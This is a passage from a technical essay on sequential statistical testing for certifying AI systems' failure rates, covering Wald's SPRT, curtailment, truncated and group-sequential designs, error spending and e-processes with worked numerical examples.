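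Retrying interrupted runs can distort results even when the system being tested did not cause the interruptions. In *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, Grabowski had a model write 100,000 literary pieces of varying length, then simulated random interruptions that hit 10% of the requests. Longer pieces took longer to write, so they were more likely to be interrupted, and their replacements were often short. After the retries, the average length had fallen by 19% and the number of novel chapters by 22%. If an agent's longest runs are also the most likely to fail, retrying interrupted runs will lower its measured failure rate in the same way.

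### Habits that do no harm

An evaluator can still look at the results during testing and stop before running every planned trial. Doing so weakens the false-pass guarantee only when it gives an unsafe system an extra way to pass.

Stopping once a pass has become impossible creates no such opportunity. In the 773-trial test, that means stopping at the fourth failure. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics text, calls this *curtailment*. Curtailment doesn't change either error rate, but it affects the estimate of the failure rate. If the fourth failure comes at trial n, 4/n is too high on average, while 3/(n − 1) is unbiased.

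An evaluator can also stop when a pass is unlikely but still possible. This is called stopping for *futility*. It cannot raise the chance of a false pass, but it will reject some good systems that would have passed. Suppose the evaluator abandons the 773-trial test if two failures occur in the first 100 trials. For a system at the limit, the test will stop there 26% of the time, saving 673 trials. For a good system, it will stop there 1.7% of the time, so the total chance of rejection rises from 7.1% to at most 8.8%, still under the permitted 10%. The evaluator must not discard the abandoned run and start another.

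Watching the failure count during a run is harmless if it affects neither when the test ends nor which trials are included. Ending early for a reason unrelated to the results, such as an outage on a shared server, is also harmless if the evaluator recalculates the bound for the number of trials completed.

Some retries are safe too. Grabowski notes that requests can be retried if the interruptions are unrelated to the requests' length. Chrome for Developers' *Build your evaluation pipeline* recommends retrying the AI judge when the system has already answered and only the judge's request has failed. If the judge keeps failing, it recommends recording an error instead of a failed test. Retrying the judge doesn't give the system a second attempt, because the judge grades the same answer. The evaluator still has to account for any trial that ends without a grade, and the cautious choice in a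 safety test is to count it as a failure.

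## How does Wald's sequential probability ratio test reach a verdict early?

The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) lets an evaluator check the results after every trial and stop as soon as they favour one failure rate over another strongly enough. Each check requires stronger evidence than the single check in a fixed-size test, so that repeated checking doesn't produce many more false passes.

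Wald's test came out of wartime weapons testing. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces Friedman's account of a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, who thought it wasteful to fix the number of test firings beforehand. Schuyler said a seasoned ordnance officer could often see the answer after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred. In 1943, Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then in a wartime statistics group at Columbia University, took the problem to their colleague Abraham Wald. Wallis, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), recalled that Wald phoned the next day to say that tests that could stop early might exist but would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later Wald phoned again to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to build them. He published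 the theory as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

### Keeping score

Wald's test compares two exact failure rates, which in the running example are the 1% limit and the 0.2% target. After each trial, the evaluator calculates how probable the results so far would be at each rate and divides one probability by the other. For k failures in n trials, this *likelihood ratio* is

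Λ = (p1/p0)^k · ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n − k).

A ratio above 1 favours the target and a ratio below 1 favours the limit. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. The logarithm of the ratio is a running score that starts at zero. A clean trial adds 0.00805 and a failure subtracts 1.609, so one failure cancels about 200 clean trials. A failure counts for more because it is five times as likely at the limit as at the target, while a clean trial is almost equally likely at either rate.

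The evaluator also needs two boundaries, which Wald set from the permitted error rates:

- The system passes when the score reaches ln((1 − beta)/alpha) = ln(18) = 2.890.
- It fails when the score falls to ln(beta/(1 − alpha)) = ln(0.105) = −2.251.

Between the boundaries, the evaluator runs another trial. Since the score depends only on the number of trials and the number of failures, the evaluator can work out the whole test in advance:

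| Failures so far | SPRT passes the system at trial | Size of the fixed-size test that allows as many | SPRT fails the system if the latest failure came by trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 299 | |
| 1 | 561 | 473 | never |
| 2 | 762 | 628 | 122 |
| 3 | 963 | 773 | 323 |
| 4 | 1,164 | 913 | 524 |

Suppose a system fails at trial 150 and again at trial 400. The first failure lowers the score from 1.20 to −0.41. The score climbs back to 1.59 by trial 399, and the second failure lowers it almost to zero. If there are no more failures, the system passes the test at trial 762. If both failures had come within the first 100 trials, the system would have failed the test at the second one.

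The earliest possible pass requires 61 more clean trials than the zero-failure test, but the evaluator can continue after a failure without breaking the guarantee. The previous section's evaluator, who extended a test from 299 trials to 473 and then 628, gave a system at the limit a 9.3% chance of passing. Under the SPRT, the same system has a 2.7% chance of passing at trial 360, 1.3% at 561, 0.6% at 762 and 0.3% at 963. These chances roughly halve each time, so their sum does not rise far above 5% however long testing continues.

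### Why the boundaries limit both errors

Consider every possible sequence of results that ends in a pass. At the moment of passing, the likelihood ratio is at least 18, so each of these sequences is at least 18 times as probable at the target as at the limit. Adding up the sequences gives

P(pass at the target) ≥ 18 · P(pass at the limit).

A probability can't exceed 1, so a system at the limit passes at most 1/18 of the time, or 5.6%. If the test passes 90% of the systems at the target, as intended, the bound on false passes is 0.90/18, or 5%. The lower boundary limits false fails in the same way. Every sequence that ends in a fail is at most 0.105 times as probable at the target as at the limit, so if 95% of the systems at the limit fail, at most 10% of those at the target do.

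The argument places no restriction on when a sequence ends, which is why checking after every trial does no damage. (A later section treats likelihood ratios as bets and extends the same reasoning to other stopping rules.)

The test compares only two failure rates, but its error guarantees also cover the rates beyond them. Turning some of a system's clean trials into failures can only lower its score, so it cannot change a fail into a pass. A system with a failure rate of 2% is therefore less likely to pass than one at 1%, and a system that never fails is certain to pass at trial 360.

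The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that the inequalities still hold for dependent observations if the evaluator computes the likelihood ratio from their joint distribution. Evaluators usually don't know that distribution for an AI system. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* warns that applying the ordinary formula to dependent data can produce error rates orders of magnitude above the target.

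### How many trials to expect

The length of an SPRT varies from run to run, but a short calculation gives its approximate average. Wald proved that for a sum of independent steps, the average total at the stopping point equals the average step multiplied by the average number of steps. This equation, *Wald's identity*, holds even though when the test stops depends on the results so far.

For a system at the 0.2% target, the average change in the score per trial is

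0.998 × 0.00805 − 0.002 × 1.609 = 0.00481.

The score finishes at about 2.890 in the 90% of runs that pass and at about −2.251 in the 10% that fail, so its average at the end is 2.376. Dividing 2.376 by 0.00481 gives about 494 trials.

When the true failure rate is at the 1% limit, the log-likelihood ratio changes by an average of −0.00813 per trial and averages −1.994 when the test stops, so the test takes about 245 trials on average. A fixed-size test that meets the same error rates takes 773. The sequential test ends sooner for bad systems than for good ones, mainly because two early failures are enough for a fail, while passing takes 360 trials even with no failures.

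### When the score overshoots

Both calculations assume that the score lands exactly on a boundary. In practice it usually goes a little past, which is called *overshoot*. In the running example, a clean trial raises the score by only 0.008, so a passing score barely exceeds 2.890, but a failure lowers it by 1.609, so a failing score can end as low as −3.86.

When a system fails the test, the evidence against it is therefore usually stronger than the boundary required. An exact calculation puts the chance of a false fail at 6.0%, well below the permitted 10%. But this also pushes the chance of a false pass slightly over its limit. The chance of a false pass is at most 1/18 of the chance that a system at the target passes, and because that chance is 94% instead of 90%, the bound rises to 5.2%. The true chance of a false pass is also 5.2%, because overshoot on the passing side is so small.

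Wald did not consider this a practical problem, and QuantEcon quotes his conclusion that the approximate boundaries cannot appreciably increase either error. QuantEcon's own simulation supports him, with actual error rates of 1.2% and 2.2% where 5% and 10% were permitted. However, its measurements were so informative that a run took 1.59 observations on average, and the likelihood ratio often went far past either boundary. Failure counts near zero are a harder case. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that Wald's usual boundaries guarantee only that the two error rates add up to at most alpha + beta, and that the false pass rate is at most alpha/(1 − beta), which is 5.6% here.

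To guarantee at most a 5% chance of a false pass, the evaluator can raise the passing boundary to a likelihood ratio of 1/alpha, or 20, and lower the failing boundary to beta, or 0.1. The argument above then bounds each error separately, without any assumption about the other. Each passing point comes 13 trials later, so a clean record passes at trial 373 instead of 360. The change seems worth this small delay, since it removes the doubt about the 5% limit and lowers the chance of a false pass to about 4.7%.

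Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the evidence lost to overshoot. Before each trial, they calculate how far the likelihood ratio could jump past the boundary, cut off the excess, and enlarge the next step to compensate. The resulting test keeps both guarantees and never stops later than the test with boundaries at 1/alpha and beta. In their simulations, it also needed fewer samples than the test with Wald's usual boundaries. The method can recover little on the passing side of the running example, where the ratio can exceed its boundary by at most 0.8%.

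Overshoot also lengthens the test, because the score moves further than Wald's formula assumes. With Wald's boundaries, the exact averages are 532 trials at the target and 311 at the limit, compared with 494 and 245 from the formula. The formula is good enough for a first estimate, but an evaluator budgeting for rare failures should compute the exact figures.

### An application to AI agents

AgentAssay, the agent-testing framework introduced earlier, uses the SPRT to check whether an agent has got worse after a change. Bhardwaj's null hypothesis is that the agent still meets its required success rate, and the alternative is that its success rate is lower than that by some margin. The boundary formulas are the same as above, but the verdicts are swapped, because alpha here limits the chance of wrongly failing an agent and beta limits the chance of wrongly passing one.

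Bhardwaj's worked example sets alpha at 5% and beta at 10%. This may suit a developer who runs the test on every code change and wants few false alarms, but someone certifying safety should swap the two numbers. In the example, the required success rate is 90% and the deteriorated rate is 80%. The test passes an agent after 20 straight successes with the original error rates, and after 25 with the rates swapped.

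The example reports expected lengths of 52 trials for an agent at 90% and 34 for an agent at 80%, compared with 109 for a fixed-size test. These figures don't follow from the paper's own formulas:

| | Printed | Calculated from the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| SPRT, agent at 90% | 52 | 54.4 |
| SPRT, agent at 80% | 34 | 53.5 |
| Fixed-size test | 109 | 190 |

The formula for the first row also has a reversed sign in its denominator, so as written it gives a negative number of trials. The 34 matters most because it makes the test look much quicker at catching a deteriorated agent than at clearing a good one, when the two lengths are nearly equal.

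The formula that gives 190 includes a factor of 2 for comparing two samples, so 190 is not a fair baseline either. The planning formula for a single rate, used earlier for the fixed-size test, gives about 101 trials. Compared with that, the SPRT would save a little under half the trials on average, whichever rate is correct.

Bhardwaj also ran the test on real agents, covering ten combinations of model and task with 25 repetitions of each. The SPRT stopped after 22 trials, compared with 100 for the fixed-size test, and the paper reports a saving of 78%. Every agent succeeded on every trial, so the score took the same steps each time and the test always stopped at the same point. A run without failures passes in the fewest possible trials, so 78% is the best case for that test and weak evidence of its average saving. The success rate also never dropped during the experiment, so the results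 could not show how often the SPRT would miss a drop.

The running example shows that the usual boundaries don't guarantee that the two error rates stay within alpha and beta, although the paper states that Wald's boundaries do.

### What the optimality theorem promises

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error probabilities at or below the SPRT's has a shorter average length at either of the two rates the SPRT compares. The theorem uses the SPRT's actual error probabilities, not the ones the evaluator specified. In the running example, any test with at most a 5.2% chance of a false pass at the limit and at most a 6.0% chance of a false fail at the target must average at least 311 trials at the limit and 532 at the target.

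Encyclopedia of Mathematics puts the average saving over a fixed-size test at 50% or more in many cases. Some of that saving is available without the SPRT. Curtailing the 773-trial test at its fourth failure cuts the average to 393 trials for a system at the limit, so the fairest comparison is with that version:

| True failure rate | Average trials, SPRT | Average trials, 773-trial test stopped at the fourth failure |
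|---|---|---|
| 0% | 360 | 773 |
| 0.2% | 532 | 759 |
| 0.4% | 645 | 685 |
| 0.5% | 625 | 632 |
| 1% | 311 | 393 |
| 5% | 40 | 80 |

The SPRT saves the most trials when the system is clearly good or clearly bad, and almost none when its failure rate is halfway between the target and the limit.

At a failure rate of about 0.5%, one trial in 201 fails on average, and that failure cancels the effect of the clean trials on the score. The score then has no tendency to rise or fall, so it reaches a boundary only by chance. The average test length peaks at a slightly lower rate, about 0.4%, because a failure changes the score far more than a clean trial does, and failures become rarer as the rate falls.

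Sources differ on how serious this weakness is. Armitage, in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, finds it remarkable that in many practical cases even the longest average test length is below that of the equivalent fixed-size test. Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026), in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, warn that the average can significantly exceed the fixed size when neither assumed rate is correct. Both can be right, because the answer depends on the permitted error rates. For normally distributed measurements with equal error rates, Wald's approximations put the longest average at about 80% of the fixed size when the error rates are 5%, 98% when they are 1%, and 125% when they are 0.1%. An evaluator who wants very small error rates therefore risks a longer test than the fixed-size one, unless the system's failure rate is close to one of the two assumed rates or outside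 the range between them.

### Protecting against the slow cases

In the 1950s, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked for a different kind of optimal test, one that minimises the largest average number of trials across all possible failure rates. Gary Lorden later proposed an approximate solution, the *2-SPRT*, which uses a third rate between the limit and the target. The evaluator runs two tests side by side on the same trials. One can only reject the limit and the other can only reject the target, each in favour of the middle rate, and the first to reject decides the verdict.

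Suppose the evaluator in the running example chooses 0.45% as the middle rate. The system passes once its results are 20 times as probable at 0.45% as at 1%, and fails once they are 10 times as probable at 0.45% as at 0.2%. The earlier argument about sequences still bounds both errors. The two boundaries now converge instead of running parallel, so every run ends within about 1,700 trials. But a system with no failed trials passes at trial 541, compared with trial 373 under the SPRT with the same guarantees.

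*Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) compares the 2-SPRT with Wald's SPRT on a test of 30% against 50%, with both error rates set at 5%. The largest average number of trials is 45.2 for the 2-SPRT. For the SPRT, it is 50.8 with boundaries adjusted to give exactly the same error rates, and 56.9 with Wald's usual boundaries. In this case, adjusting the boundaries saves slightly more trials than switching to the 2-SPRT.

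Exact solutions to Kiefer and Weiss's problem used to require heavy computation. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, provide a program that finds them for pass-or-fail trials. It starts from the last trial the test could need and works backwards, deciding at each point whether another trial is worth running. It then searches for the failure rate at which the test takes longest. The method reached the exact solution in every case they tried, but they doubt that anyone will prove it always does.

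These designs assume that every trial has the same failure rate. Fauss and colleagues drop that assumption and limit the test's average length for every possible source of data. They show that under that limit, if the decision to stop cannot be random, no sequential test makes fewer errors than a fixed-size one. The savings from stopping early thus depend on the data being roughly what the evaluator expects.

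An average also doesn't show how long the longest runs are. The SPRT ends eventually with probability 1, but it has no maximum length. If a system failed on every 201st trial, the score would rise to about 1.6 and drop back to about zero each time, and testing would continue far beyond any realistic budget. Random results rarely follow such a regular pattern, but in the running example, about 5% of runs at the target rate have still reached neither boundary after 1,000 trials. At a failure rate of 0.4%, about 16% have reached neither.

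## How can a sequential test be kept within a fixed budget?

The SPRT is short on average but has no maximum length. Novikov and colleagues calculated its length for a test of a 5% failure rate against a 15% failure rate, with both error rates at 5%. If the true failure rate is 8.2%, the SPRT averages 72 trials, compared with 93 for a fixed-size test, but about one run in a hundred takes 269 or more. An evaluator with a fixed budget can start from a fixed-size test and find points where it can safely stop early, or start from the SPRT and cap its length.

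### Stopping once the verdict is settled

Curtailment is the safest way to shorten a fixed-size test. As explained earlier, stopping the 773-trial test at the fourth failure leaves both error rates unchanged. *Multiple Category-Lot Quality Assurance Sampling*, which applies curtailment to surveys of a parasitic disease, states that its error rates are also unchanged.

The average test length falls to 393 trials for a system at the limit, but only to 759 for a good system, because just 7% of a good system's runs reach a fourth failure.

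*A stochastically curtailed two-arm randomised phase II trial design for binary outcomes* describes a rule that also stops once a pass is guaranteed. Here, even a system that never fails would stop only three trials early, because after 770 trials without a failure, the last three can't produce four failures. Curtailment therefore saves trials mainly on bad systems.

### Cutting the SPRT off at 1,000 trials

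The SPRT has the opposite strength, since a system with no failures passes at trial 360. Suppose the evaluator uses Wald's usual boundaries, stops at trial 1,000 whatever the score, and does not certify a system that is still undecided. This cut-off cannot raise the chance of a false pass, because it only removes passes that would have come after trial 1,000. It lowers that chance from 5.2% to 4.9%.

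It also removes late passes by good systems. A system at the target passes 88.9% of the time instead of 94.0%. Otherwise it fails (5.8%) or is still undecided at trial 1,000 (5.3%), and the combined 11.1% exceeds the 10% allowed.

The evaluator could recover some of those passes by forcing a verdict at the cut-off. *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007) follows Wald's version, which chooses whichever hypothesis the likelihood ratio favours at that point. Both error rates must then include the runs this last step decides wrongly. In the running example, the evaluator would pass any undecided system with four failures at trial 1,000. Good systems would then pass 92.5% of the time, but systems at the limit would pass 5.7% of the time, which is above the guaranteed maximum of 5%.

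It works better to change the failing boundary. The SPRT fails a system that has two failures in its first 122 trials, although that system could still pass at trial 762 if it had no more. Suppose the evaluator keeps the SPRT's passing points (trial 360 with no failures, 561 with one, 762 with two and 963 with three) and otherwise stops only at the fourth failure, when a pass within the budget is no longer possible. This *963-trial test* meets both requirements:

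| Test | False passes at the limit | Good systems passed | Average trials, good system | Average trials, system at the limit | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT with no cut-off | 5.2% | 94.0% | 532 | 311 | no maximum |
| SPRT cut off, undecided not certified | 4.9% | 88.9% | 514 | 302 | 1,000 |
| SPRT cut off, verdict forced | 5.7% | 92.5% | 514 | 302 | 1,000 |
| 963-trial test | 5.0% | 90.6% | 523 | 384 | 963 |
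| 773-trial test, curtailed | 5.0% | 92.9% | 759 | 393 | 773 |

Compared with the curtailed 773-trial test, the 963-trial test saves about 30% of the trials on a good system and a few trials on a bad one, but it passes slightly fewer good systems and occasionally runs longer. It never ends undecided, because every run either reaches a passing point or has a fourth failure.

The evaluator may still abandon a run that looks hopeless. The 963-trial test's false-pass rate, 4.995% before rounding, is calculated as if no run is abandoned, so giving up early can only lower it. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a stroke trial, SHINE, whose futility rules were *nonbinding*, meaning that its organisers could overrule a signal to stop for futility. They did stop, after 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. An evaluator who wants the same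 freedom should calculate the false-pass rate as if there were no futility rule. The 4.9% for the cut-off SPRT is correct only if the evaluator always stops at the failing boundary.

### Calculating the exact error rates

The percentages in the table come from a short calculation that works for any test with a maximum length. Let u(n, k) be the probability that the test is still running after n trials with k failures. Each new trial either succeeds and leaves k alone or fails and raises it by one, so

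u(n, k) = (1 − p) · u(n − 1, k) + p · u(n − 1, k − 1).

The calculation starts from u(0, 0) = 1. Whenever a combination of n and k is a stopping point, the evaluator adds its probability to the total for the corresponding verdict and sets u to zero so that it isn't counted again. Running the calculation with p at 1% gives the chance of a false pass, and running it at 0.2% gives the chance that a good system passes.

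In the 963-trial test, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 2.68% chance of reaching trial 360 with no failures and passing there. It has a 9.76% chance of reaching trial 360 with exactly one failure. To pass at trial 561, it then needs 201 trials without a failure, which happens 13.3% of the time, so this route adds 1.29 percentage points to the probability of passing. The passing points at trials 762 and 963 add 0.66 and 0.36 points, for a total of 4.995%. The calculation tracks at most three failures over 963 trials, so it takes under 4,000 steps and fits in a spreadsheet.

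Novikov and colleagues ran a similar calculation backwards from the last trial. They expected it to work for any test with a maximum length but left the proof for later. *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems* (2022) gives general formulas for such tests. It calculates the average length by summing the probabilities of reaching each trial.

This calculation replaces Wald's approximations and makes overshoot irrelevant. An evaluator can choose a set of stopping points, calculate both error rates, and adjust the points until the rates are acceptable, as long as they finish before the first trial. The calculation still assumes that trials are independent and have the same failure rate.

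### Whether stopping early has to cost power

Most tests that can stop early have less *power* (the chance of passing a system that deserves it) than a test that checks the results once, at the end of the same budget. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) with 100 normally distributed measurements, a fixed-size test detects a real effect 91% of the time, while a one-sided version of the SPRT detects it by the last measurement 79% of the time. The gap is smaller in the running example, where a single check at trial 1,000, allowing four failures, passes 94.8% of good systems, compared with 90.6% for the 963-trial test.

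Koning and van Meer show how to turn any fixed-size test into a sequential one that reaches the same verdict at the end, and so has the same power. After each trial, the evaluator calculates the probability that a system exactly at the limit would go on to pass, given the results so far. For the 773-trial test, this probability starts at 5%, rises with each clean trial and falls with each failure. The test stays valid throughout in the sense that, if the system is at the limit, the rises and falls balance and the average probability is 5% wherever the evaluator stops.

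For an evaluator who needs only a pass or fail, though, this adds nothing to curtailment. If the system has not failed, the value is 49% after 400 trials, 90% after 600 and 99.4% after 700. It reaches 100% only at trial 770, when curtailment would also pass the system.

The value is more useful for changing plans partway. Koning and van Meer prove that the evaluator can stop at any point and use the current value as the permitted error rate of a new test on fresh trials. Suppose a system has two failures after 600 trials, and the original plan allows at most one more in the remaining 173. The value is then 48%. The evaluator could instead run the 400 trials left in the budget and allow up to three more failures, since a system at the limit would pass that test only 43% of the time, which is within the permitted 48%. A good system's chance of passing from that point rises from 95% to 99%.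 This method avoids the mistake of the evaluator who extended a 299-trial test after a failure and gave each extension a fresh 5%, because the new test uses only the error that the first one has left.

A test can stop before the value reaches 100%, but this raises the bound on its error rate. Lan and colleagues proposed in 1982 that a test could stop once the value passes some threshold. Koning and van Meer cite their result that the error rate is then at most the original rate divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a clean record passes the 773-trial test at about trial 600, and the bound on false passes rises from 5% to 5.6%. To keep the bound at 5%, the evaluator would have to start from a test with a 4.5% error rate. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, also stop when the predicted chance of rejecting the null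 hypothesis is high enough, and they report near-optimal power. For failure rates near zero, the 963-trial test is still much faster, because it can pass a clean system at trial 360.

### A few planned looks

Checking after every trial may be impractical if the trials run in large batches or people have to grade the results. Organisers of clinical trials face the same difficulty and usually plan a handful of analyses instead. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ham, Jasin and Zhao, 2026) defines a *group-sequential* test as one in which the total sample is fixed in advance and the test can stop at any of several planned analyses. Each analysis needs its own cutoff, and the cutoffs together must keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

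The two best-known sets of cutoffs divide that 5% differently. Pocock's cutoffs require the same strength of evidence at every look. With five looks, Ciolino and colleagues put the threshold at a two-sided p-value of about 0.016. The O'Brien-Fleming cutoffs are extremely strict at first and relax to about 0.04 at the last look, so the final analysis is almost the same as in a trial with no early looks. Researchers may choose between them according to how serious a mistake would be. The protocol of a drug trial, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, uses O'Brien-Fleming-type cutoffs to decide whether the drugs work but Pocock's to check for harm. A quarter of the way through, the result must be 4.33 standard errors from zero to show benefit, but only 2.37 to show harm.

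Lan and DeMets made both schemes more flexible with *error spending*. The evaluator chooses in advance how much of the permitted error the test may have used by each fraction t of the budget. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives their formulas. For a 5% error rate, the Pocock-like formula is 0.05 · ln(1 + (e − 1)t), and the O'Brien-Fleming-like formula is 2(1 − Φ(1.96/√t)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The evaluator can then change the timing of the looks, provided the results don't influence it. If a batch happens to end at trial 520 instead of 500, the evaluator recalculates the cutoff for 520.

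With looks at every quarter of the 1,000 trials, the formulas release the 5% as follows:

| Trials | Pocock-like, total released | O'Brien-Fleming-like, total released |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 750 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At each look, the evaluator allows as many failures as possible while keeping the probability that a system at the limit has passed by then within the total released so far. Neither schedule permits a pass at trial 250, because a system at the limit has no failures by then 8.1% of the time, which is more than either has released. By trial 500, that probability falls to 0.66%. The Pocock-like schedule has released enough to permit a pass with no failures, but the O'Brien-Fleming-like schedule has released only 0.56% (before rounding) and does not. Neither permits a pass with one failure at trial 500, which would bring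 the total to 4.0%.

But the evaluator doesn't have to use a standard schedule. Any division of the 5% is valid if it is fixed beforehand, including one that releases 4% by trial 500. All three designs below also stop as soon as a pass becomes impossible:

| | O'Brien-Fleming-like | Pocock-like | Front-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures allowed at 500 | no pass possible | 0 | 1 |
| Failures allowed at 750 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
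| Failures allowed at 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| False passes at the limit | 3.7% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Good systems passed | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.4% |
| Average trials, good system | 787 | 694 | 573 |
| Average trials, system at the limit | 492 | 490 | 386 |

The O'Brien-Fleming-like design takes more trials on average than the curtailed 773-trial test, whether the system is good or has a failure rate at the limit. The front-loaded design meets both error requirements with three useful looks and takes an average of 573 trials to judge a good system. Checking after every trial, as in the 963-trial test, lowers that average to 523, so three looks achieve most of the saving.

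Ham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had a computer choose the cutoffs. Their method simulates many runs with and without a real effect, then searches for the cutoffs that give the shortest average test while meeting both error limits. The best cutoffs usually used much of the permitted error early in the test. In simulations with continuous measurements, they shortened the average test by 5% to 10% compared with the cutoffs of Pocock and of Lan and DeMets, and by 25% to 35% compared with those of O'Brien and Fleming. The front-loaded design saves 17% and 27%, partly because it passes fewer good systems.

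One reason to be more cautious early on is that early results are unstable, as Ciolino and colleagues stress. Another is that stopping a medical trial early leaves less data on side effects. A safety evaluator may likewise want more trials than the verdict requires, such as to see what kinds of failure occur. When the aim is to save budget, that is a reason to set a minimum number of trials rather than to use O'Brien-Fleming cutoffs.

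The designs in the table use different amounts of the permitted 5% because failures come in whole numbers. A single look at trial 1,000 uses only 2.9%, because allowing a fifth failure would raise the chance of a false pass to 6.6%. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that the most powerful test of a given length may therefore have to consider when failures occur as well as how many there are. Early looks also make the timing of failures matter. The front-loaded design passes a system that has one failure by trial 500, even if it would have had five by trial 1,000.

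### Boundaries for comparing two systems

Robotics researchers have gone furthest in designing sequential tests for small budgets. Snyder and colleagues built a test called STEP that compares the success rates of two robot control policies. The evaluator fixes the maximum number of trials and the permitted error rate, and STEP makes an equal share of that error available at each trial. At each step, it calculates how likely every possible pair of success counts would be if the new policy were no better than the old one. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then selects as many of these pairs as the available error allows, and STEP declares the new policy better if the observed counts match one of them.

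STEP has to control the error at every success rate the two policies might share, so it checks a grid of rates. Certification against a fixed limit is simpler, because a system exactly at the limit is always the worst case. With STEP's even schedule, a system with no failures in the running example would pass at trial 392.

Snyder and colleagues report that their method, STEP, needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials per policy, while the two earlier methods needed 554 and 578. Most of the advantage came from the task closest to a rare-event test, in which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. STEP needed 225 trials on that task, and the others needed 329 and 417. On a task with success rates of 40% and 56%, one of the earlier methods needed slightly fewer trials than STEP.

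Experiments on real robots by Snyder and colleagues suggest that a high maximum adds few trials when the two policies' success rates differ widely. With success rates of 56% and 92%, STEP stopped after 19 trials per policy when the maximum was 50, and after 23 when it was 500. But when the rates were 59% and 68%, all the methods reached the maximum of 100 without a decision. The researchers estimate that a confident verdict would have required a maximum of about 500.

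A follow-up method, N-SCORE, accepts partial credit as well as success or failure. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) tested it on five simulated tasks and five real ones, for which a fixed-size test would take 2,000 and 500 runs in total. When they scored runs only as successes or failures, stopping early saved 25% to 35% of the runs in simulation and 16% to 25% on real robots. With partial credit, it saved about 70% in simulation and about 45% on real robots. In one real task, cutting an apple, no method could tell the policies apart in 50 trials each using successes alone, but N-SCORE did so in 29 using partial credit.

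For plain successes and failures, STEP remained faster than N-SCORE, which leaves some of the permitted error unused. The paper words its main theorem as a bound on the chance that a rejected null hypothesis is true, but its argument bounds the chance of rejecting a true one, which is the usual guarantee. A safety evaluator can't adopt partial credit just to save trials, because an average score measures something different from a failure rate. A system that nearly always scores well could still fail completely in 2% of trials. Partial credit would help if the requirement concerned average severity.

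### Planned looks on an AI benchmark

Arviv and colleagues applied group-sequential testing to 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used Pocock's cutoffs on a benchmark of about 14,400 examples, starting with 600 and adding 100 at a time. Testing used 20% of the examples when it stopped once the 95% interval was within ±2.5 points of the score, about 30% for ±2 points, and about half for ±1.5 points. These savings are useful for a leaderboard, but intervals this wide could not show that a failure rate is below 1%.

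They also compared 1,000 pairs of leading models. When the scores differed by more than 2 points, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When the scores differed by less than 1.2 points, the test typically ran through the whole benchmark without separating the models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also concludes that sequential methods may need almost every example in close cases.

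Overall, Arviv and colleagues' method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. Their sequential test could use up to twelve times as many examples, so this difference is not evidence that sequential tests have more power. They acknowledge that a fixed-size analysis is more reliable per example.

With their method, users can stop at any planned look without losing the statistical guarantees, because Pocock's correction makes the intervals at all of those looks hold simultaneously with 95% probability. But the method also assumes independent observations, an approximately normal test statistic and a number of looks fixed in advance. The last assumption rules out adding a look because the results seem promising, or continuing past the final one because they fell just short. Their remark that users may in principle stop "for any reason" would therefore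 be dangerous in a safety test if read without these conditions.

The normal approximation fails even if the evaluator follows the plan exactly. Suppose an evaluator uses this approach in the running example, with five looks from trial 600 to trial 1,000, and passes the system when the upper end of the interval drops below 1%. Pocock's cutoff for five looks is 2.41 standard errors. At trial 600, a system with two failures has an observed rate of 0.33% and an upper end of 0.90%, so it passes. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has two or fewer failures by then 6.1% of the time, so the first look alone exceeds the 5% chance of a wrong pass allowed across all five. Exact binomial cutoffs would fix this, but the evaluator would still have to keep to the planned looks.

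## How can a test stay valid under any stopping rule?

In every design in the previous section, the evaluator fixes the passing points and the maximum number of trials before starting, and the 5% guarantee holds only if they keep to both. But a manager may double the budget after a promising start, or another team may offer to add trials. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence whose guarantee holds despite such changes, because it doesn't depend on why the evaluator stops or continues.

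### Betting that the system is safe

An e-process is easiest to understand as a gambler's capital. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a bettor who starts with 1 unit, bets before each observation at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true, and carries whatever is left into the next round. If the bettor's capital grows large, the odds were probably wrong, which is evidence against the null hypothesis.

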